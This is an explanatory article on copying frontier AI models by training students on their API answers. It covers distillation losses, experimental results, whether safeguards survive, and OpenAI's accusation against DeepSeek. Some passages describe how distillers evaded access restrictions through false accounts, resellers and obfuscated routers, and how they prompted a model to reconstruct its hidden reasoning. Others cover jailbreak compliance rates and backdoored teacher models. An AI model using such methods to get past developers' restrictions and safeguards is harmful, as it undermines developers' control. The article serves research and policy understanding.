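# Unauthorized Distillation of Frontier AI Models Through API Access

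## How a model can be copied from its answers

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distillation is unauthorized when the teacher's owner has forbidden it. Since January 2025, American developers and officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without authorization. That month David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" against the Chinese company DeepSeek, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. By September 2026, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies were alleging distillation "at an industrial scale". Their advisory, which Kobie (2026) quotes in *What is AI distillation?*, still describes distillation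 in general as "a legitimate and useful technique".

### Weights and answers

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. Given some text, the program computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model without its developer. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that this file is several terabytes for today's leading models and that training one costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

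Customers don't need the file, because they use the model through an application programming interface, or API. Their software sends a request, the developer's computers run the model, and an answer comes back. A request together with its answer is an exchange. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one such service, lists the contents of a reply, chiefly the text, the reason the model stopped and a count of tokens for billing. On some models a customer can also ask for probabilities, but only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. The reply doesn't include the weights, so the developer can sell answers and remain the only party able to run the model.

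A model's answers reveal some of what it has learned, even to someone who can't see its weights. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, suggested that a habit of identifying a model's knowledge with its weights had held researchers back. They preferred to think of that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Two networks with different weights can implement nearly the same mapping. Each exchange with an API reveals one point of the mapping, and a buyer who collects enough points can train a second network on them.

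### From prompts to a student

The buyer starts with a model of its own and chooses prompts. The prompts largely determine which abilities that model will gain, so a company that wants its model to program better sends programming problems. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes a typical prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to back its conclusions with complete reasoning. An ordinary customer might well write the same thing once, but Anthropic describes variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times.

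The buyer's software then sends the prompts, saves the answers and filters them. A program can check answers in mathematics and code. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a filter for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with outside tools. The builder keeps a teacher's run only if it led to the correct final answer. Filtering can make the training set more accurate than the teacher. If the teacher solves 60 out of 100 problems, the student trains only on the 60 successes, but it learns nothing about the other 40 problems.

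The last step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. This can be done on a small scale. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned each student on 4,000 teacher answers, freezing the student's original weights and adjusting only a small set of added ones. The students received only prompts paired with answers, not the teacher's weights, probabilities or training data.

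### What the text leaves out

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the student's predictions are from a target. In the original form of distillation the target is the teacher's full set of probabilities. Hinton and colleagues worked mainly with networks that sort images and sounds into classes. Such a network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

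$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher value flattens the probabilities, so that the small ones count for more in training. With $q_i$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_i$ for the student's, both at the same temperature, the loss is

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

Hinton and colleagues added a second loss term, with a lower weight, for the correct label when they knew it. In a language model, the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the trainer sums the loss over every position in the text.

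Much of the information in a teacher model's output is in the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot, and its probabilities reflect the difference. In one of their tests, a student model that had never seen a handwritten 3 during training still recognised 98.6% of them after the researchers corrected its bias against that digit.

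A customer who receives only text cannot compute this loss. *SODA* (2026) calls text-only access the practical reality for anyone distilling GPT-5 or Claude. What remains is the ordinary next-token loss of fine-tuning. If the teacher answered prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, then

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where each term uses the probability that the student gives to the teacher's actual token, after the prompt and the tokens before it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a collapsed version of the older loss: the target becomes 1 for the token that the teacher happened to produce and 0 for all the others.

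A vocabulary of three words is enough to show the damage. Suppose the sentence so far is "He is coughing because he has a", and the teacher and two possible students give these probabilities for the next word (temperature 1, natural logarithms):

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| virus | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| fracture | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| **Loss on full probabilities** | | 0.77 | 1.34 |
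| **Loss on the text "cold"** | | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When measured against the teacher's full probabilities, student A's loss is already close to 0.68, the lowest possible in this example and the loss a perfect copy of the teacher would have. Student B's loss is much higher because it rates a fracture as a likely cause of coughing. When measured against the text alone, the two students have the same loss, because it depends only on the probability they give to "cold", which is 0.50 for both.

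A training step changes each word's score in proportion to the target minus the student's probability. The teacher gives "virus" a probability of 0.28 and student B gives it 0.05, so training on the full probabilities raises the word's score in proportion to 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23. Training on the text sets the target for "virus" to 0, which lowers its score in proportion to 0.05 and moves the student further from the teacher.

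A buyer can recover some of this by asking again. Out of 100 answers to the same prompt, about 70 would read "cold", 28 "virus" and 2 "fracture", and the average text loss over those answers approaches the full loss. This works for one-word answers, but whole sentences have so many possible versions that any single one represents very little of what the teacher might have written. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) found that the one machine translation they kept for each German–English sentence held on average about 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Even so, a much smaller student trained on those single outputs came close to its teacher. Text-only access therefore makes copying less efficient, but it is a weak barrier. Text is also easier to use in one respect, since any model can train on it, whereas the full loss requires teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

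The teacher's text also combines its decisions with the way it phrased them. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) makes this point about agents that operate websites. A small student has to learn the teacher's tone and wording as well as which button to click, so style takes up some of its training.

### Grading attempts and setting tasks

Fine-tuning on finished answers has another weakness that better probabilities would not fix: the student is trained only on situations that the teacher reached. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a mathematical solution, where the teacher's solution no longer shows how to continue once the student has made a wrong step. Small errors can compound, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

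One remedy is to let the student make its own attempts and use the teacher as a grader. The buyer has the student write, say, four solutions to a problem and sends them to the teacher with a rubric, a list of what a good solution must contain. If the teacher scores them 2, 4, 5 and 9, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score, makes the student more likely to produce the solution that earned 9 and less likely to produce the one that earned 2. The teacher never has to write a solution for the student to imitate. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude for rubric-based grading of this kind. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small student gained far more on competition mathematics from rubric-based training than from fine-tuning on a teacher's text.

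A model other than the teacher can grade the student's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewarded the student for answers that looked like the teacher's. The separate model keeps learning as the student improves. This method needs only ordinary answers from the API, so the buyer never sends it a grading request.

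A teacher model can also write tasks for the student to train on. Reinforcement learning requires many problems, preferably ones with answers that a program can check, such as a piece of broken code with tests that the repaired version must pass. Good problems take human experts time to write. Anthropic says the two main aims of the distillers it has observed are to collect answers for direct training and to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks. When the teacher supplies the tasks, the student may learn by solving them itself, without being trained on any of the teacher's solutions.

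### Why reasoning traces are worth more

Recent models write out a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. In Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, the company describes Claude restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping those that fail. The guide's own example asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The answer is 21. The working is

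$$1071 = 2 \times 462 + 147, \qquad 462 = 3 \times 147 + 21, \qquad 147 = 7 \times 21$$

A student trained only on the answer has one or two tokens to learn from, and the next-token loss trains it to produce 21 in one step. If the training data includes the working, the student has a target at every step, and each step is easy given the one before, so it can learn a procedure that also works for other numbers. The difference matters more for a long proof or a search for a software bug, where the final answer may show almost none of the false starts and checks that led to it.

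Developers therefore withhold reasoning traces. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company bills customers for reasoning tokens but does not show them, though it offers summaries on request. In the sample usage figures there, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw chain of thought either, and its newer models omit even the summary by default. Anthropic says in *Preserved thinking*, a notice to its customers, that illicit distillers want the capabilities of advanced models, "especially thinking".

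A model's answers can reveal some of its reasoning even when its chain of thought is hidden. Nolan pointed out in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1 concealed its chain of thought but still gave step-by-step answers that might be enough to train a rival. A buyer can also ask for an explanation afterward. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. This reconstruction may differ from the model's original reasoning, but the buyer can still train a student model on it. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a variant in which the buyer asks the teacher model to explain how it arrived at a grade, then trains the student on the explanation.

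### With permission and without

Authorized and unauthorized distillation use the same training process. They differ in whether the teacher model's owner gave permission, which a file of prompts and answers doesn't show.

In the simplest authorized case, a developer shrinks its own model. Toner testified that Google distills its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. An outside customer can also have permission. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) reports that Apple has "complete access" to Gemini inside Google's data centres and may distill it into smaller models for its own devices. That is much more access than an API customer gets. According to The Information's original report, quoted in MacTech's *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026), Apple's smaller models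 can imitate Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers.

Some customers buy access and then use the answers in ways the terms forbid, typically to train a competing model. xAI may be an example. *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Musk, xAI's founder, admitted in court in April 2026 that the company had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, though his admission does not establish that xAI broke a contract. Other buyers conceal who they are. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it alleges that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies reached the model through false accounts and businesses that resell access. The boundary is less clear for academics, who often distill commercial models in their research. Toner describes this as largely accepted, so long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

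In all of these cases, the weights stay with their owner unless the owner chooses to give a partner access. Weight theft means copying the file by breaking into the developer's systems or getting help from an insider. The thief then has the model with all its abilities and can run or modify it without paying for the training. Distillation cannot steal a model wholesale in this way, as Toner told the senators. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own model, but the developer still needs a model to start from, chips to train it, and people with the expertise to do so.

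## What experiments show a student model gains

Experts disagree about how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation, partly because outsiders rarely know which teacher a commercial model had or what data its developer used. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the teacher, student and training examples themselves and testing the result. The best-known early experiment found that students learned a teacher's style but little else. The gains became much larger once researchers began training students on reasoning traces in late 2024.

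### Style without knowledge

In early 2023, many people in the technology industry thought that inexpensive imitation models had almost matched ChatGPT. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, estimated that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea by fine-tuning open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

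The students did much worse on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more conversations didn't help, and the students got no better at coding or problem solving. They had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did the same 13% of the time. The student with the most training data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for ChatGPT itself on a second try. Crowd workers with no expert knowledge often mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

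Copying ChatGPT on a narrow task already worked, however. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. Training on those raised the 13-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, which uses far more text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring out what it already knows. They advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. Their explanation has held up better than the claim in the paper's title. Open base models did improve, and a small amount of the right data could then bring out a great deal of what they knew.

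### What reasoning traces changed

The 2023 student models had trained on finished answers. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Within two months, a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had distilled o1-mini, the smaller model in the series (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *O1 Replication Journey*). Customers could see only a summary of o1-mini's reasoning, so the group prompted it to expand the summary into full working. Their student was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model already strong in mathematics. They fine-tuned it first on detailed step-by-step solutions and then on tens of thousands of samples from o1-mini.

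The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems with whole-number answers and is meant for strong high-school students. The student solved 13, o1-preview 12 and o1-mini 21. Huang and colleagues presented this as surpassing o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) pointed out that the student had not surpassed its teacher, o1-mini. A one-problem lead is also weak evidence that the student is better than o1-preview. It is more striking that the group needed only API access and ordinary fine-tuning.

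In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that far less data was enough. They collected 59,029 questions and recorded the reasoning traces and answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave. They discarded questions that either of two open models could already solve, then drew 1,000 from the rest across 50 subjects, favoring those with long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

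The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 afterward. It solved 17 when the researchers made it reason longer by adding "Wait" each time it would have stopped. Gemini solved 18. Training on all 59,000 examples did not substantially improve the results further, while training on 1,000 examples chosen at random, or only for length or variety, led to AIME results about 30% worse on average.

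An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the chosen set correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones to capture the reasoning process. A set of 1,000 examples, nearly half of them wrong, seems unlikely to have taught the student much new mathematics. More likely, it already knew most of the mathematics and learned to work at length and check itself. Because a few traces can have this effect, some researchers want to alter them before customers see them, as in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026).

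DeepSeek's researchers compared distillation with its main alternative in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The teacher was the company's own reasoning model, R1, so this was authorized distillation. They trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. They fine-tuned another on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and gave it no reinforcement learning at all. The scores below are percentages:

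| | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model won on every test, but the comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, which a student's developer doesn't have to pay. The advantage may also shrink as models get larger. In DeepSeek's early trials, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gains on small models but worked well on large ones. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its own much larger base model using only reinforcement learning, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. A developer with a strong enough base model and enough chips can therefore achieve most of the performance without a teacher's traces in that stage of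 training, so the traces save the most for a developer that has neither.

Student models still gain little factual knowledge. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 10,750 mathematical examples. Its answers to open-ended questions improved from 81.6 to 88.0 on one automatic rating. But its accuracy on a set of short factual questions stayed at about 10%, and its accuracy on a Chinese factual test fell from 69.1% to 62.7%.

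### When a teacher is worth having

All of these students were capable models before the experiment began. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied students that learn from a teacher from the very start of training. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

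$$L_S = L_T + g \left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and the teacher's loss on ordinary text, where lower is better. $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining symbols are positive constants the researchers estimated from their runs.

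As the student grows and trains for longer, the bracket in the first equation shrinks toward zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, $L_T$. A better teacher lowers $L_T$ but raises $g$, because its predictions are harder for the student to imitate. For a weak enough student, the rise in $g$ outweighs the fall in $L_T$, so improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap.

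Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only when the student's training budget stayed below a threshold and the teacher already existed or had other uses. The threshold rises with the student's size, and it exists because ordinary training catches up once it has enough data. If a developer must train a teacher to produce a single student, training the student directly is more efficient.

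Someone who buys answers through an API meets the condition about the teacher, since the teacher's owner has already paid to train it. But the formula can't be used to estimate how much such a buyer gains, because Busbridge and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's full probabilities, which API customers don't get, and on far more text than fine-tuning uses.

### Copying skill at programming

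By 2026 much of the research had moved from mathematics to agents that repair software. The training examples are long because each one records the many steps the teacher took to make a repair. A common benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, where the model has to change the code so that it passes the relevant tests.

*Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) presents more than 200,000 recorded runs in nine programming languages from two teacher models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. Students trained on these runs solved up to 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 36.8% of the harder SWE-bench Pro. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Verified in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

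Training on a teacher's attempts can also make a student worse. *SWE-OPD* (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter student on a 27-billion-parameter teacher's attempts at 5,000 training tasks. It kept every attempt, including those that failed or had incomplete records. The student's scores fell on all three benchmarks, by between 1.4% and 3.1%. The researchers expect that keeping only the successful attempts would have recovered part of the loss, but they left that test for later. By contrast, the student in s1 improved on data that was nearly half wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues had selected their examples for difficulty and used a larger student, and either could explain the difference.

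Careful selection seems to matter more than volume here too. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compares a new way of constructing training runs with the common practice of keeping whichever teacher runs pass the tests. The new method did better, and using its extra computing time to generate four times as many additional teacher runs didn't close the gap. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports gains of up to 63% over the base model on SWE-bench Verified from a small, selected set of runs, which would take a model from 190 solved problems to about 310. The paper's explanation, similar to the one from 2023, is that a few good examples are enough if the base model can already understand code and use tools.

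The number of exchanges a buyer collects is therefore a poor measure of what it has gained. Training on a small dataset can also still require substantial hardware. *SWE-Trail* (2026) used datasets of only 1,500 runs, but fine-tuning its main student, which had 124 billion parameters, required 128 H800 chips.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model that learns only by imitation also trains on the teacher's errors. For that reason, Gudibande and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both treated the teacher's ability as a rough ceiling. In the mathematics experiments above, every student scored below its teacher on single attempts.

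A student can sometimes end up with a lower loss than its teacher. This happened in some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, even though their formula rules it out by always adding a positive term to $L_T$. In DeepSeek's results, a 70-billion-parameter student built on Meta's Llama tied its teacher, R1, on AIME when both used majority voting. The student averaged 70.0%, but scored 86.7% when the researchers had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. DeepSeek reports the same 86.7% for R1 with majority voting. This is one exam with 30 problems, so the tie doesn't show that the two models are equally able.

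A developer can improve on plain imitation by dropping the teacher's wrong answers before training and by following the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the score depends on the task instead of the teacher. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its distilled models to show what distillation achieves by itself, and said that adding it could raise their performance substantially. The ceiling therefore limits what a student learns from copied answers, but a company that starts from those answers can go beyond it. However, DeepSeek's researchers thought that advancing the frontier itself might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

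### Traits that pass unnoticed

Students can also acquire traits that their developers never looked for. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, had it generate data that seemed unrelated to that trait, and found that students trained on the data acquired the trait anyway, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) examines a question they left open: how the effect grows as researchers weaken the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Subliminal learning requires the teacher and the student to share a base model, so a company that fine-tunes its own base model on Claude's answers is unlikely to transfer Claude's traits this way.

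The form of the training data also affects what a student inherits. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse to answer almost every time it appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit substantially more. Behaviour related to a benchmark, by contrast, passed to students even through sequences of numbers that the teacher had generated. The paper concludes that broad properties can survive training on text, but that whether a student inherits behaviour that appears only under rare conditions depends much more on the training method and on how often the student sees the trigger.

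### Whether safeguards survive copying

Safeguards are also behaviours that appear only under certain conditions. American developers train their models to refuse requests for help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Some of these developers argue that unauthorized copies lose such safeguards. Anthropic has warned that copies are unlikely to keep them, which would let dangerous abilities spread without safeguards.

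This is plausible because ordinary programming problems are unlikely to trigger refusals from the teacher, and a filter that keeps only correct solutions will remove any that occur. Developers also use separate programs to screen requests and answers, and a student can't acquire those programs by training on text.

A student can, however, learn refusals as it learns any other output. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students' writing became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT output, because the students had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. The training data came from the general public's conversations, which presumably included plenty of requests that ChatGPT turned down. A buyer who collects only mathematics and code would have few refusals in the data.

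A student model may not keep the refusals it has learned. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes small students, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of a teacher with strong safeguards. Attempts to get harmful answers from them succeeded 0.31% of the time before further fine-tuning and 15.47% of the time after it. Safety lasted better when the teacher had learned it during its original training and then supervised the student's own outputs.

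A student may also lose some of its own safeguards. Huang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 600 safety questions before and after its mathematical training. It gave 566 safe answers before and 558 after, with the whole decline in one of the three question sets. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) finds larger changes in models distilled from reasoning teachers. They gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary models. Toxicity on such prompts rose less, from 17.7% to 20.3%, but protection of private information improved.

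Government tests have found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. The American models it tested complied with 8%. In DeepSeek's own tests with jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.2%.

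These results don't show that distillation is the cause. DeepSeek's earlier model V3, built on the same base as R1, gave unsafe answers to only 36.4% of the same jailbreak prompts. The difference must come from the later training, which for R1 concentrated on reasoning. Reasoning training can weaken safeguards even without a teacher model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* found that toxicity on harmless prompts moved further from the baseline in models trained to reason by direct fine-tuning or reinforcement learning than in distilled models.

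The evaluations from 2026 are more mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also attempted to build exploits. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results can't show which models refuse more. When CAISI evaluated the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it measured ability and political censorship but reported no results on safeguards.

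Even the direct comparisons are uneven. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards by running the downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai applies to its service, while the American models had their developers' filters switched on. When DeepSeek added its own filter to R1, unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts fell from 85.9% to 4.3%, but people who download R1's weights don't have such a filter unless they build one. They can also remove an open-weight model's remaining refusals, as CAISI notes, so even a student that had copied all its teacher's refusals would offer little protection once its developer published the weights.

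## OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose parent is the investment firm High-Flyer, released the general-purpose model V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base model as V3. R1 rivalled some of the best American models, and anyone could download its weights. OpenAI had announced o1 only four months earlier and hidden the model's reasoning traces, so many people in the industry wondered how DeepSeek had caught up so quickly.

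### The case from 2024 to 2026

Within days, Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed individuals they believed might be linked to DeepSeek "exfiltrating" a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The data was the models' output, not their weights, although "exfiltrating" usually describes a break-in. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's and had cut off the accounts' access on suspicion of distillation.

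Sacks made his remark about "substantial evidence" that same week but did not say what the evidence was. OpenAI was more cautious in public, telling reporters it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek might have inappropriately distilled its models. TRT World's *Microsoft probes if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data* also reports a much broader complaint from officials that Chinese companies and others were constantly trying to replicate leading American models.

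OpenAI went further in private, where it began raising concerns soon after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). In 2025 it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards in its models to extract the models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data. That April the committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. A year later, Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, quoted that finding to the committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026).

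On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memorandum titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI's claims that it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers", which hide where a request comes from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. According to Mahmood, OpenAI reported similar behaviour by several other large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and said that some distillers now used its models to simulate human feedback as well as to write training data.

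Much of OpenAI's accusation concerns what DeepSeek did after releasing R1. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI alleges that the copying continued through the past year while DeepSeek reportedly prepared a major new model. Later conduct may make the earlier accusation more believable, but it can't establish how DeepSeek trained R1. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, treated that as settled. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* quotes him as saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

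### What account records can prove

OpenAI's strongest possible evidence is its own account records. An API operator can see which account sent a request, how the customer paid, the prompt and the model's answer. A hundred thousand requests to solve mathematics problems with full working would be hard to explain as ordinary use. If payment details or network addresses also linked the requests to DeepSeek's staff, OpenAI could show that the company had collected answers from OpenAI's models.

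The purpose of a request is harder to establish when the volume is smaller. AI developers routinely send answers to a rival's model for grading, because several common benchmarks work that way. DeepSeek, for example, reports results on Arena-Hard, which uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge. A log of DeepSeek employees asking GPT-4 to compare answers could therefore come from an evaluation. It would be evidence of distillation if DeepSeek then used the grades to choose or rewrite its training data, as OpenAI alleges. But OpenAI's records don't cover what customers do with the answers on their own computers.

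Hiding the source of the requests suggests that someone knew OpenAI would object, but it doesn't show that the requests were for distillation. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, so a Chinese developer would have to disguise even an innocent evaluation.

The published claims also lack most of the detail needed to judge them. According to Bloomberg Government, Microsoft's researchers only believed that the individuals might be linked to DeepSeek, and "a large amount of data" is vague. *s1*, the experiment with Gemini's reasoning traces, needed only 1,000 examples to change a model's behaviour, so even a small transfer could have mattered, though a large one could also have contributed little.

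Just Security argues that OpenAI's disclosure corroborates the pattern in Anthropic's report of the same month, which included DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader. Separate records from two companies are better evidence than records from one, but Anthropic's records concern Claude and can't confirm what happened on OpenAI's service.

### Why a model might call itself ChatGPT

When V3 came out, users noticed that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. Mahmood presents this as a sign of how extensively DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The misidentification is evidence that ChatGPT's text, or text about ChatGPT, was in the training data, but it is poor evidence of how the text got there.

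By 2024 the open web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT. People posted their conversations, websites published generated articles, and programmers pasted answers into forums. A developer's crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) collects this text, and the base model learns to predict it token by token. Suppose a crawl contains 100 passages in which a chatbot answers the question "Which model are you?", and in 80 of them the answer is ChatGPT. Training pushes the model toward giving that answer about 80% of the time. The model has no separate knowledge of who made it, so it can call itself ChatGPT even if nobody queried OpenAI's API to train it.

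Developers normally correct the answer during fine-tuning by adding examples in which the model gives its proper name. DeepSeek lists such a category, "self-cognition", among the data it reused from V3 to train R1. If there are few examples, or a user asks in an unusual way, the model can still give the answer that is more common on the web. How often a model calls itself ChatGPT therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly its developer trained it to give its own name. A company that had distilled ChatGPT on a huge scale could stop its model from calling itself ChatGPT with some search-and-replace and a few hundred examples.

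Besides crawling ChatGPT output by accident or collecting it systematically through the API, a developer can deliberately fine-tune on ChatGPT conversations that other people have already posted, as Gudibande and colleagues did in their 2023 experiment. OpenAI's records would then contain no requests from the developer.

Contamination is a weaker explanation for R1's reasoning, because o1's hidden reasoning traces can't have been common on the web. Nobody has published proof that R1 was trained on long passages of those traces. If someone did, the passages would most likely have come from deliberate extraction.

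### Similar outputs and official statements

OpenAI told the committee in 2025 that R1's reasoning sometimes had structures and phrases that matched the behaviour of OpenAI's own models. Such similarities can narrow down the possible sources of a model's training data, but common phrases are less useful for this than rare ones. Two models trained on the same web pages and mathematics problems will both write "wait, let me check that", and DeepSeek reports that a model trained only by reinforcement learning came to use "wait" much more often on its own.

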